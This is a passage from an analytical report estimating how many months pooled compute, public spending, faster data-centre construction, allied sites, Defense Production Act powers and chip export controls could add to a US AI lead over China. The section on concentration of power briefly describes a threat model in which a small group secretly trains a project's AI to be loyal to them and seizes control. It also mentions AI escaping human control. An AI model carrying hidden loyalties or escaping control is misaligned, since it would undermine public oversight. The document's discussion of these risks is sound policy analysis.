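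These figures imply very different values of α. In August, half the compute goes with half the pace, so α is about 1. In February, five times the compute goes with only 1.3 times the speed-up, so α is about 0.2. OpenBrain's extra chips would make its research 150% faster at the first value and 20% faster at the second. Other things differ between the two dates, including the quality of DeepCent's models and American cyberattacks on it. The speed-ups are also measured against each company's own pace without AI, which may hide part of OpenBrain's advantage. The story shows how the parts fit together, but it provides no evidence about α.

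### What acceleration does to a lead in months

Faster research can shorten or lengthen a lead, depending on who speeds up and when. If both countries speed up on the same day, the lead gets shorter, as explained earlier. But if AI speeds up a project's research only once the project reaches a certain level, the leader speeds up first. A follower that later goes through the same stages at the same speed stays the same number of months behind, even though the capability gap on any given day becomes much larger. If the follower also has fewer chips, it takes longer to go through those stages and the lead grows.

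By August 2027 in the story, DeepCent has reached the level that OpenBrain passed two months earlier. OpenBrain's methods are improving 25 times as fast as human researchers alone could manage, so two months of its work equal up to 50 months of theirs. DeepCent's AI gives it only a tenfold speed-up, so at that rate it would need up to five months to reach OpenBrain's current level.

Faster research also reaches its limits sooner. Kokotajlo and colleagues give the example of a line of research that people would exhaust in five to ten years. AI working 100 times as fast would exhaust it in 18 to 37 days. The leader would then stop pulling ahead, and a rival a few months behind could catch up unless the leader had found a new approach or obtained more chips.

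## What could public money and faster construction add?

Besides pooling the chips a country already has, a government could pay for more of them or help companies build data centres sooner. American companies already invest so much that public spending on the scale of the Apollo programme would lengthen a fully pooled project's lead by less than a month. Opening a fifth of new data centres a year early might add a little over a month, if there were chips to put in them.

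### The two-year estimate

Berg and Ho's finding that pooling alone is worth about a year of growth in compute was a side result of a larger calculation. In July 2025 they asked what a national project could do if the government also spent as heavily as it had on the atomic bomb or the Moon landings. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of US national income at its peak, equivalent to about $122 billion a year today. NASA's budget during Apollo peaked at 0.8%, equivalent to $244 billion a year today.

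They assumed that the project would spend the larger sum every year for three years, that a fifth of the money would go to costs other than hardware, and that each dollar would buy 30% more computing speed each year. If all the chips then worked on a single training run for 100 days, at 40% of their peak speed, the run would use 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP.

Berg and Ho made a second estimate by projecting Nvidia's sales to American companies. Those sales would give the United States about 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, enough for a 100-day run of about 3 × 10^29 FLOP. Their headline figure of 2 × 10^29 FLOP lies between the two estimates and is about two years ahead of the trend.

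The second estimate extrapolates private purchases, which Berg and Ho expected to average $230 billion a year, and assumes one project gets all the chips. It includes no public money. Apollo-scale spending would only have matched what companies were already going to spend.

Fourfold growth each year for two years is a 16-fold increase, and pooling accounts for a factor of 4 or 5. Much of the rest probably comes from using every chip for one training run. Final training runs normally use only a small part of a developer's compute, so a project following this plan would have to give up nearly all its experiments for 100 days. Because methods also improve sixfold a year, the full 16-fold increase is worth 10 or 11 months of capability rather than two years.

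Berg and Ho thought electricity would not be a serious obstacle. They calculated that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average consumption of 5.7. Developers had recently planned 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired plants for 2027, which would be enough.

But 7.4 gigawatts is probably too low. Berg and Ho start from about 1.4 kilowatts for each H100, including cooling, which agrees with Epoch AI's rule that a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips. They then allow for more efficient future chips, which is reasonable, and multiply by 0.4 because the chips run at 40% of their peak speed. Chips still use a lot of power while they wait for data, though. Without the multiplication by 0.4, the figure is 18.5 gigawatts, twice the capacity of the planned gas plants.

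A single site with 27 million H100-equivalents is also unlikely by 2027. Epoch AI finds that the record for compute in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The current record holder, Colossus 2, has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, so at that pace a site with 27 million would open around mid-2029. A project in 2027 would have to spread its training run over many sites, where it could use the power that companies had already arranged for their own chips.

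The chips themselves have arrived faster than Berg and Ho expected. The United States had about 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If its total has grown 2.6-fold a year, as the world's has, it passed 27 million in about September 2026, more than a year earlier than they expected and without a national project. Berg and Ho counted only Nvidia's chips, which are about two thirds of the total. By that count, the United States reaches 27 million in early 2027.

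### Public money beside private money

Private spending has grown far beyond the figures in Berg and Ho's comparison with Apollo. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined 2026 spending plans of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at $720 billion to $740 billion. The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier.

Some of that money pays for warehouses and foreign sites. Epoch AI's narrower measure covers only data centres, computing hardware and networking in the United States. This investment reached 1.4% of national income in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7%. Companies were already spending three and a half times the Manhattan Project's share of national income and nearly twice Apollo's.

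An extra $244 billion of government spending in 2026 would equal a third of what the four companies plan to spend. If a public dollar bought as much compute as a private one, the country would add about a third more compute that year than it otherwise would. Its total would reach about 44 million H100-equivalents by December instead of 36 million, an increase of a fifth. National compute grows 2.6-fold a year and methods improve sixfold, so effective compute grows about 16-fold. For a project that already had all of the country's chips, a fifth more compute would add 12 × ln(1.2) / ln(16), or 0.8 months, to its lead. Spending at the Manhattan Project's level instead would add about 0.4 months.

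The same money would do more for a single developer. It would buy about 7.5 million H100-equivalents. Giving these to OpenAI, which may have about 7 million by the end of 2026, would roughly double its compute and put it nearly three months ahead of where it would otherwise be.

These estimates assume that someone can supply the extra chips. Demand still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) finds that demand for AI models' output is growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering data-centre capacity. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said, "We still have demand that exceeds supply," as quoted in Chittum's *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026).

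If supply can't grow, a government that buys chips mostly takes them from other buyers. In the extreme case, companies keep spending the same amount, the government adds a third to the total and prices rise by a third. The government then gets a quarter of the year's new chips, but the country gets no more chips overall. If OpenAI received the government's share, it would still come out almost two months ahead, even after higher prices cut its own purchases by a quarter. In effect, the government would be pooling compute by outbidding the other companies.

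Public money would matter more if private investment faltered, and there were signs of strain in autumn 2026. Chittum reports that Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after investment, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost almost 13% of its market value in one day after disappointing results, and Amazon's shares fell about 7%. Heavy AI spending was only part of the reason, since investors also worried about Google's search business. Microsoft's shares rose about 4% that week despite similar spending.

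Companies that invest more than they earn depend on lenders and shareholders, so falling share prices could eventually slow construction. In August 2026, before share prices fell, Epoch AI judged in a case study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on leading developers' compute. If private spending dropped by a third, Apollo-scale public spending would roughly fill the gap, which would protect the existing lead without lengthening it.

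### Speed matters more than subsidies

Governments can also change the terms on which companies build. The most detailed comparison of such measures is *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. It models the costs and revenues of a 100-megawatt AI data centre over 12 years in each of ten countries. Such a data centre in the United States would be worth about $10 billion to its owner. The table shows how much different setbacks would reduce that value.

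| Change | Loss to the owner |
|---|---|
| Opening a year late | $550 million |
| Electricity costs twice as much | $441 million |
| No state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Opening three months late | $178 million |
| 20% tariff on servers assembled in Taiwan, with buyers paying 60% of it | $172 million |
| No immediate tax deduction for equipment | $61 million |

Electricity prices matter less than many officials assume because chips are so expensive. IFP, an American think tank, calculated in early 2025 that an H100 and its share of the data centre cost about $11,250 a year over four years, and that electricity added only 5%.

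Phillips-Robins and colleagues call their results tentative because much of the relevant data is private. The estimated cost of delay also depends heavily on the discount rate. The model treats money received a year later as worth about 6% less, so moving all of a data centre's income and costs back by a year reduces its value by a little under 6%, almost exactly the 5.5% loss they report. A higher discount rate would make the loss larger.

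The model measures profit, whereas a government trying to lengthen a lead cares about when the compute becomes available. A tax cut worth $338 million makes a data centre more profitable but doesn't get it running any sooner. For such a government, the dollar figures therefore understate the case for faster construction.

### What each lever changes

Subsidies for chip factories, such as those in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, affect where companies make chips. Factories take years to build, so new subsidies would add little compute in the next year or two. Their main benefit is protection against losing Taiwan's factories in a war. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, the Cambridge researcher Belfield (2024) was unsure how well the American subsidies would work, because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC planned to keep its most advanced production at home.

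Tax relief mainly influences which country or state a company chooses. India offers foreign data-centre operators a 20-year tax holiday, which could save a 100-megawatt site more than half a billion dollars. Phillips-Robins and colleagues consider this poor value, because faster approvals could benefit the owner as much and would cost the government far less.

A loan guarantee is a government promise to repay the lender if the borrower can't. Guarantees are most useful for power plants, which usually take longer to pay for themselves than an AI data centre lasts. IFP argues that investors demand high returns from new kinds of plant, such as small nuclear reactors, because their costs and completion dates are uncertain. By taking on some of that risk, the government would get more of them built, but probably too late to affect a lead in the next few years.

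Buyers in North America wait an average of more than two years, and sometimes as long as five, for large transformers, which change the voltage of electricity. GE Vernova, a leading maker of gas turbines, has sold its entire output through 2028. A manufacturer may still hesitate to build another factory if it fears a later slump. Guaranteed purchases can encourage it to expand by removing some of that risk, but they won't help if the real shortage is of skilled workers or materials. A priority order works faster but only moves one customer ahead of the others.

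Local governments have limited control over what companies build on federal land. IFP proposed "Special Compute Zones" on such land and around nuclear plants or retiring coal plants, which already have power lines. Each would hold clusters of at least 5 gigawatts. In return for land, permits and help with financing, companies would have to protect their models against Chinese state hackers. That condition may matter more than the extra compute, since a stolen model could erase the lead.

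Faster permits can save months at little public cost. OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, got its first permit for on-site gas turbines within two weeks of applying. Amazon went ahead with building a large site for Anthropic in Indiana while officials were still processing air-quality permits. The site had nearly 500 megawatts running within 18 months.

Connecting to the grid is the biggest problem for most operators. New power plants typically wait five to seven years for a connection in most of the United States but only two or three in Texas. The Texas grid operator connects plants before it has finished upgrading its lines, and tells them to cut output when the lines are full. Charging for places in the queue also helps, because developers drop about two thirds of their data centres' requests for power when they have to pay. A company can avoid the queue by generating its own electricity,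 which may save a year or more. But on-site power is more expensive, and the turbines are scarce.

### Faster construction in months

Suppose these reforms let the United States open a fifth of each year's new capacity a year early. If national compute grows 2.6-fold a year, next year's additions will equal 1.6 times the country's current compute. Opening a fifth of them a year early would give the country 0.2 × 1.6, or 32%, more compute today. The table shows the result for a project with all of the country's compute.

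| Share of new capacity opening a year sooner | Extra compute | Months, compute alone | Months, with 6× algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16% | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| 20% | 32% | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 80% | 7.4 | 2.6 |
| All | 160% | 12 | 4.2 |

The gain lasts only as long as the faster schedule does. If the government speeds up a single year's projects and then returns to the old pace, the gain disappears after a year, when those data centres would have opened anyway.

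Opening a data centre early helps only if chips are already available to fill it. Epoch AI estimates that 4 to 8 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025 were not yet running. If the proportion is the same in the United States, switching on every waiting chip there at once would add one to about two months to the lead. No reform could entirely eliminate the delay between selling a chip and running it, so faster construction would probably add about a month or less until chip production catches up.

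Local opposition could slow construction. Data centres are unpopular in polls, mainly because people fear higher electricity prices and job losses. Legislators have proposed blocking new ones even in Virginia, long a centre of the industry, and in lightly regulated Georgia and Oklahoma. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think a national moratorium is unlikely but expect opposition to keep growing. If protests and lawsuits delayed a fifth of new capacity by a year, national compute would be 12% lower than planned, which would set a pooled project back by about half a month.

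### Pooling with allies

A government could also look for chips and building sites in friendly countries, but the chips would add little. The European Union has less than 5% of the world's AI compute, or at most about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Adding them to America's 14 million would lengthen the lead by about a third of a month. All the countries outside the United States and China have about 4 million, including chips in the Gulf states and those that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia. Adding all of these would lengthen the lead by only a month.

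Allied governments are spending heavily to catch up, with mixed results. The EU plans up to five "Gigafactories" of about 100,000 chips each, but more than a year after it announced the programme, no construction had begun. France has announced investment commitments of €109 billion and prepared sites where companies can build quickly. Britain promises cheaper electricity and grid connections up to five years sooner in its AI Growth Zones.

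Phillips-Robins and colleagues favour a loose coalition in which allies share the work of building data centres and supplying parts. Their model suggests that the coalition's value would depend on where the data centres were built. A large project takes about 24 months from approval to first operation in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. Finland and Canada are better prospects, and both would overtake the United States in the model's ranking if American projects slowed by a year. Allied sites are therefore most useful as a reserve in case American grids run out of capacity or local opposition spreads.

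A coalition of this kind would not give a single project control of the chips. Belfield proposes a closer arrangement in which allies and companies share the costs of a joint project led by the United States. The allies would expect a say in decisions and a share of the benefits, though Belfield expects the US government to make the final decisions. Including more countries also creates more opportunities for leaks.

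Allies could also slow a project that excluded them. TSMC makes Nvidia's most advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML makes machines TSMC needs to produce them. Belfield suggests that allied governments could withhold these chips and machines and start their own project, though he doubts that Asian countries dependent on American military protection would go that far. If they did, the United States would lose far more than the month or so that chips from abroad could add.

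## Can a government pool private compute, and what would be lost?

The US government can already put a national project first in line for new chips. Taking chips that companies are already using would be much harder unless the companies agreed or Congress passed a new law. A project that overcame these obstacles might be able to use about half the compute running in the country, which would put it about four months ahead of where the largest developer would otherwise be. If the project were slow and bureaucratic, it could lose that gain within a year or two.

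### Priority orders and allocation

The most relevant law is the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in 1950 to supply the Korean War. As Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, Title I lets the president make private companies fill government orders before all others, make them accept government contracts, and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for national defence.

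Federal agencies regularly use priority orders, even for software. The other two powers are largely untested. The government used allocation to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic, but has rarely used it otherwise. CSET's *A DPA for the 21st Century*, which treats the Act as an important tool for governing AI, suggests allocation may be best kept for emergencies.

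The reach of these powers depends partly on whether a company already sells what the government wants. Under the regulations, a company can normally refuse an order for a service it doesn't perform, though the Commerce Department can override this. Cloud companies already sell compute by renting out chips, but a company that uses its chips only for its own services could argue that it doesn't sell compute.

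The government would then have to rely on allocation. The word "facilities" seems to cover data centres, but Rozenshtein notes that courts are sceptical when officials claim vast powers from ambiguous wording. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) reaches a similar view. Read literally, the Act would allow something close to nationalisation, but this probably would not work in practice without approval from Congress or the courts.

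Before using Title I, the president must also find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government can't get enough without seriously disrupting the civilian market. In *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act*, Dodge (2024) argues that a shortage of AI chips would justify such a finding. Even then, an order to Nvidia would not bind its Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC.

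Title III of the Act lets the government buy chips, but the fund for such purchases is tiny by AI industry standards. It can carry over no more than $750 million from year to year, which would buy 30,000 H100s at $25,000 each, or about 0.3% of the compute running in the United States at the end of 2025. Congress can add more, and in 2025 it provided $1 billion. The Trump administration has used that money largely for energy, including up to $425 million for coal-fired power plants, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026).

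Most of the Act's powers appear set to lapse on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews them, as it has many times before. They were due to expire on 30 September, but a draft stopgap bill in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) would move the date. President Trump signed the stopgap law on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). A separate House bill would renew the Act until 2031 but might also narrow the president's Title I powers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). A House committee approved that bill 41 to 0.

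### Agreements, stakes and requisition

A government could avoid most of these legal problems by getting the companies to agree. The DPA lets it arrange voluntary agreements among companies and gives those that take part a defence against antitrust claims. Unlike most of the Act, this provision doesn't expire. But the companies could bargain over which chips they contributed and for how long, so the government would probably get fewer chips than it wanted.

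Equity stakes also depend on consent. In August 2025 the government took 9.9% of Intel, using money that Congress had set aside for chip factories. *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* (Harrell, 2025) finds that hardly any laws expressly authorise such stakes, but several are broad enough to allow them. A company that has agreed to a deal is unlikely to challenge it in court. A controlling stake would be harder to get, because a 1945 law bars agencies from acquiring a corporation to act as an agency unless Congress authorises it. It would also be very expensive. Anthropic alone was worth $380 billion in February 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat*, 2026).

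The DPA once allowed the president to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953, according to Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*. A year earlier, the Supreme Court had ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills on his own authority. Requisitioning data centres on a large scale would therefore probably require a new law.

The Constitution would also require the government to pay. Five million H100-equivalents would cost about $59 billion a year, based on IFP's early-2025 estimate of the cost of an H100 and its share of a data centre. Newer chips are cheaper for the same compute, but owners would also want to recover their profits, and they might claim for lost customers too. In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court ruled that rent alone was not enough compensation for a laundry the army had taken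 over during the Second World War, because the owner had lost its customers in the meantime.

### What the United States has done so far

None of the government's main steps so far pools private compute on a large scale. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The order directs the Department of Energy to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI models in one research platform. Companies can take part through agreements with the department, but the order doesn't require them to hand over chips.

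The Pentagon came closer to compulsion in its dispute with Anthropic. The company's contract barred the military from using its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the DPA unless Anthropic accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. Rozenshtein thought the government had a fairly strong case if it only wanted the existing model without the contract's restrictions, and a weaker one if it wanted Anthropic to retrain the model.

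Anthropic sued on 9 March, after the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) lists the company's five legal claims. All five concern that label and how agencies acted on it, so the lawsuit is unlikely to settle how far the DPA reaches. Rozenshtein points out that a threat can work without a court ruling if a company believes it. Refusing a DPA order is a crime, so most companies would probably comply and sue at the same time.

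In October 2026, a week after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). He did not say what powers it would have (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). Its leaders include the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). The commission enforces competition law, so its support would help if AI companies wanted to merge or cooperate closely.

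### How likely is a national project?

The best available forecast comes from *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, which describes a three-hour online workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. They estimated the chance that a government-led project would build the first AI system that makes leading research teams' progress on algorithms ten times as fast. The estimate assumes that someone develops this system in the United States by the end of 2035. A project counted as government-led only if the government decided when training started and stopped and acquired the finished model.

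The average estimate was 34%, with an average 90% range of 11% to 61%. The policy experts gave 40% and the forecasters 28%. The participants also divided this probability among five kinds of project.

| Kind of project | Probability | A reason for | A reason against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-led group of two or more laboratories | 14% | Government needn't pick one company | Rivals may work together badly |
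| One company under a voluntary contract | 9% | Companies already want to build such a system | Congress may be slow to provide money |
| Government laboratory | 4% | Government could hire the companies' staff | Its laboratories are far behind |
| Company nationalised partway through | 4% | A disaster could prompt a takeover | Staff might resign in protest |
| One company under legal compulsion | 3% | An adversary might make a breakthrough | Companies are already trying to build it |

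Only the first kind necessarily brings several laboratories together, so the probability of pooling on the scale discussed here looks lower than the 34% estimate. The estimate may also miss some cases of pooling, because the government could take over after a company has built the system.

Before making their final forecasts, the participants looked at 35 past American innovations. The government had led 78% of the very large projects but only 23% of the advances in AI. Weighting all five categories equally would give a forecast of 59%. Eight of the 11 participants raised their estimates because of these data, but most didn't change them much.

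These judgements come from a small group at a workshop held before the Pentagon's threat to Anthropic, but they are still a useful check on confident predictions in either direction.

### Technical losses

A government that pooled the country's chips could not use them all as one computer, because they come from several designers, mainly Nvidia, Google and Amazon. In a large training run, the chips work in step and regularly exchange results, so faster chips would have to wait for slower ones. For this reason, developers normally use one type of chip for each run.

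Each type of chip also needs its own software. Engineers have to rewrite the code that controls how the chips calculate and move data, then check that the model still learns properly. Anthropic already uses chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, so the problem is solvable, but a new project would need time to combine several companies' systems. If a third of its chips sat idle in the meantime, its lead would be about a month and a half shorter. It could avoid most of this loss by letting each company's engineers keep running experiments on their company's chips.

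Distance between sites causes similar problems. Suppose several sites train a model with a trillion weights of two bytes each. Sending one full set of updates between sites would take 16 seconds over a link that carries a trillion bits a second, and a training run needs many thousands of updates. The sites could exchange updates less often, but the model might then learn less from the same amount of compute.

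However, a project may not need to spread a training run over several sites. Colossus 2 alone could perform a run of about 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP in four months, nine times the size of xAI's run for Grok 3. Experiments and inference for customers, which take up most of a developer's compute, can run at separate sites with little loss. Distance between sites would matter most if a project put nearly all its chips into one run, as in Berg and Ho's calculation.

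Extra chips also can't shorten the trial runs that developers must do in sequence before a very large run. If a project needed two more trial runs, at three weeks each, its best model would arrive six weeks later.

### What customers would lose

Many of the chips a government might pool already serve customers, especially at Google and Meta. Taking them would disrupt a range of services, from online advertising to the compute that other companies rent for their own AI. Businesses would also have less access to AI, which would be a serious loss if Ding is right that a country gains more from using AI widely than from having the best model.

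Serving customers also helps pay for new chips. If companies feared that the government would take their data centres, they might build fewer. If this slowed the growth of national compute from 2.6-fold to twofold a year, after one year the country would have 23% less compute than it otherwise would, and a fully pooled project would lose about a month of its lead. The government could reduce this risk by paying well and taking chips for a fixed period.

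### How much could a project use?

The United States had about 10.5 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025, using the middle of the earlier range. The five leading developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI) were using 6.1 million, equal to 58% of the US total, although some of their chips were abroad. These figures support rough low, middle and high estimates of the usable fraction.

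The low estimate assumes that only two companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, combine their compute. Together they had about 28% of the total, and technical problems might reduce this to 25%. The middle estimate assumes that all five developers take part and lose about 15% of their compute to incompatible software, idle chips and delays, which leaves about 50% of the total. In both cases the project keeps serving the developers' customers. That doesn't reduce the multiplier, because OpenAI's own total also includes chips that serve customers.

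For the high estimate, the government also takes half of the chips that cloud customers and other services use, and engineers adapt nearly all the software. The project could then use about 75%, close to the five sevenths of American compute that one company would get under the plan in *AI 2027*.

The table shows the gain for a multiplier of 6, with compute growing fourfold and methods improving sixfold a year.

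| Estimate | Usable fraction | What the government needs | Compute compared with OpenAI's | Months gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 25% | Two willing companies | 1.5 times | 1.5 |
| Middle | 50% | All five leading developers | 3 times | 4.1 |
| High | 75% | Broad powers over cloud companies too | 4.5 times | 5.7 |

The fractions are judgements and could easily be wrong by ten percentage points or more. Pooling the same fraction also adds less lead as the largest developer's share grows. By the end of 2026, when the multiplier may be about 3.5, pooling half of the country's compute would add about two months, and pooling three quarters would add less than four. But the leading developers may also have a larger share of the country's chips by then, so an agreement among them could cover more than half.

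### Bureaucracy and lost talent

Pooled chips are worth much less without the people who know how to use them. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard (2026), who has worked on the technical side of a leading laboratory, thinks a determined government could always change the law, and that the harder question is what would happen to the laboratory afterwards. Unlike a steel foundry, a laboratory depends on staff who can leave. One or two participants in the forecasting workshop also worried that staff would resign or move to competitors, possibly abroad.

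In an analysis for Forethought, updated in March 2025, Hadshar and Davidson foresee extra bureaucracy and a possible loss of innovation in a pooled project. These could greatly shrink the project's lead, because slower research would reduce it again every year. If methods improved twofold a year instead of sixfold, the project would lose the four-month gain in the middle estimate within a year. If they improved 3.5-fold, that would take about two years. These figures leave out any speed-up from running more experiments.

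No one has good evidence on how large this slowdown would be. The Manhattan Project worked quickly under military control, but it had no competing companies to replace. A project that let its members keep separate research teams might preserve some of competition's benefits, but it would have to decide how to divide the chips among them.

### Security

A strong argument for a single project is that it would be easier to protect in some respects. It would have fewer separate security systems and fewer models to guard, and it could draw on the government's best security experts.

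But Hadshar and Davidson point out that a national project would also be a more attractive target. Rivals might attack it sooner, before its defences were ready, and with greater resources. Some risks, such as disloyal employees, depend on the number of people rather than the number of projects, so a very large project might be easier to break into. The government could also help several companies protect themselves, or require them to meet strict standards.

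A higher risk of theft could cancel out the benefit of pooling. Suppose that pooling lengthens a lead from five months to nine, and that a theft would erase it. If the risk of theft is 20% without pooling, the expected lead is four months. Pooling would leave the expected lead at four months if it raised the risk to about 56%, and would shorten it if the risk rose further.

### Concentration of power

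Hadshar and Davidson's main objection is that a single project would have too much power. Rival companies have the expertise and the motive to expose one another's misconduct, and they compete to sell their best models to the public. With no rivals in the West, one project could keep its most capable systems to itself. It would also be closely tied to the government, so there would be fewer independent institutions to restrain either. In the worst case, a small group could use the project's AI to seize permanent control of the country, perhaps by secretly training it to be loyal to them. This would be harder to detect if no one outside the project had comparable technical knowledge.

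Defenders of a single project can reply with Aschenbrenner's argument that companies racing one another will neglect safety. One careless company could release a catastrophic system, whereas a single project could stop for safety work without falling behind a domestic rival. Aschenbrenner adds that a private chief executive would be no more accountable than a president, who at least answers to voters, Congress and the courts.

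Hadshar and Davidson accept that racing between companies is a problem but think regulation could control it. They also think companies sometimes compete to be safer, for example by publishing safety research. They tentatively oppose a single project but might change their minds if several companies could not be made secure, if regulation could not restrain their race, or if AI escaping human control were a much greater danger than they believe. They put the risk of such a catastrophe below 10%, and a reader who thinks it is much higher could reasonably favor a single project.

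The project's design could also change the balance if its rules required independent oversight and let many companies adapt and sell its models. Hadshar and Davidson worry that a powerful project might later ignore such rules, whereas competing companies have to sell good products to survive.

They also argue that a single project is not inevitable. Rising costs may reduce the number of developers, but two can survive if the market's revenue is more than twice the cost of building a frontier model. To stop one developer from getting too far ahead, they suggest requiring it to sell its rivals any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. If effective compute grows 24-fold a year, this would keep rivals within about nine months of the leader.

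## How far do limits on chip sales hold a rival back?

Limits on chip sales probably keep China's best models several months further behind than they would otherwise be. If the United States had sold China advanced chips freely in 2026, the American lead would have been about four months shorter by the end of the year. But the controls take years to have their full effect, and Chinese developers can get around them. By the end of 2025, smuggled chips and chips rented abroad had moved those developers forward by about three and a half months. In 2026, the Chinese government did more than American law to keep one powerful Nvidia chip out of China.

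### How the controls work

A company that wants to export an advanced AI chip to China needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department. The controls cover Nvidia's chips even though they are made in Taiwan, because the factories there rely on American technology. BIS considers how powerful the chip is, where it is going, where the buyer is headquartered and, since November 2026, who will use it over the internet.

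The main measure of a chip's power is total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations it performs each second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 16,000. A B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, is about 2.5 times as fast, with a TPP of about 40,000. BIS reviews some licence applications "case by case" and others under a "presumption of denial", which means it will nearly always refuse.

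In October 2022, BIS introduced the first controls, which restricted chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast links to other chips, starting at the level of Nvidia's A100. Nvidia then sold China the A800 and H800, which had slower links but did arithmetic about as fast as the A100 and H100. BIS took a year to close this gap. In that year, by ChinaTalk's count, Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s. Together these had as much compute as 155,000 H100s, two and a half times that of all the A100s China had bought in the two years before the controls.

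In October 2023 BIS set much stricter limits on chips' arithmetic speed. It also began requiring a licence for sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they wanted the chips, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains. Nvidia responded with the slower H20, which it sold until April 2025.

The Biden administration's last major step, in January 2025, was the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, and some exporters took this to mean that they could sell to Chinese companies' foreign branches. BIS did not correct them until 31 May 2026. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, the 2023 licence requirement for such sales had been in force all along. NTD's *US Takes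 Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* notes that it is unclear how many chips companies exported during that year. Data centres that already had the chips could keep using them.

### What China may buy, and what it accepts

Direct sales of the powerful H200 chip became possible again in January 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials review license applications case by case for chips with a processing performance score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 qualifies because it has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 and only somewhat faster memory, but Blackwell chips like the B200 do not.

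Under the rule, the seller must certify that its exports won't delay American orders or use factory capacity that American customers need. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample of the chips. For any model, China can receive at most half as many chips as American users have. Buyers must screen their own customers. Sales to Chinese companies' branches in other countries still face a presumption of denial. The chips pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan so the government can collect a 25% tariff.

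Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. But Beijing wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips and restricted imports. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries in July as negligible. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first H200s arrived in August under Chinese import licences, and puts each company's American allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

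By November 2026 several large internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, while some 600,000 sat in Hong Kong waiting for Beijing's permission, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. In early December American law still allowed H200 sales to China, but Nvidia wasn't selling any there.

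### The new rule on rented chips

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could often rent chips that it could not buy. Wise points out in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* that BIS did not regard cloud computing as an export. To get around this, the US government now regulates chips going into foreign data centres according to how the data centres will use them.

Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence for chips they know will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold is a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, or about 750 H100s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. To rent a million H100-equivalents without reaching the threshold, Chinese companies would need more than 1,300 unconnected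 data centres.

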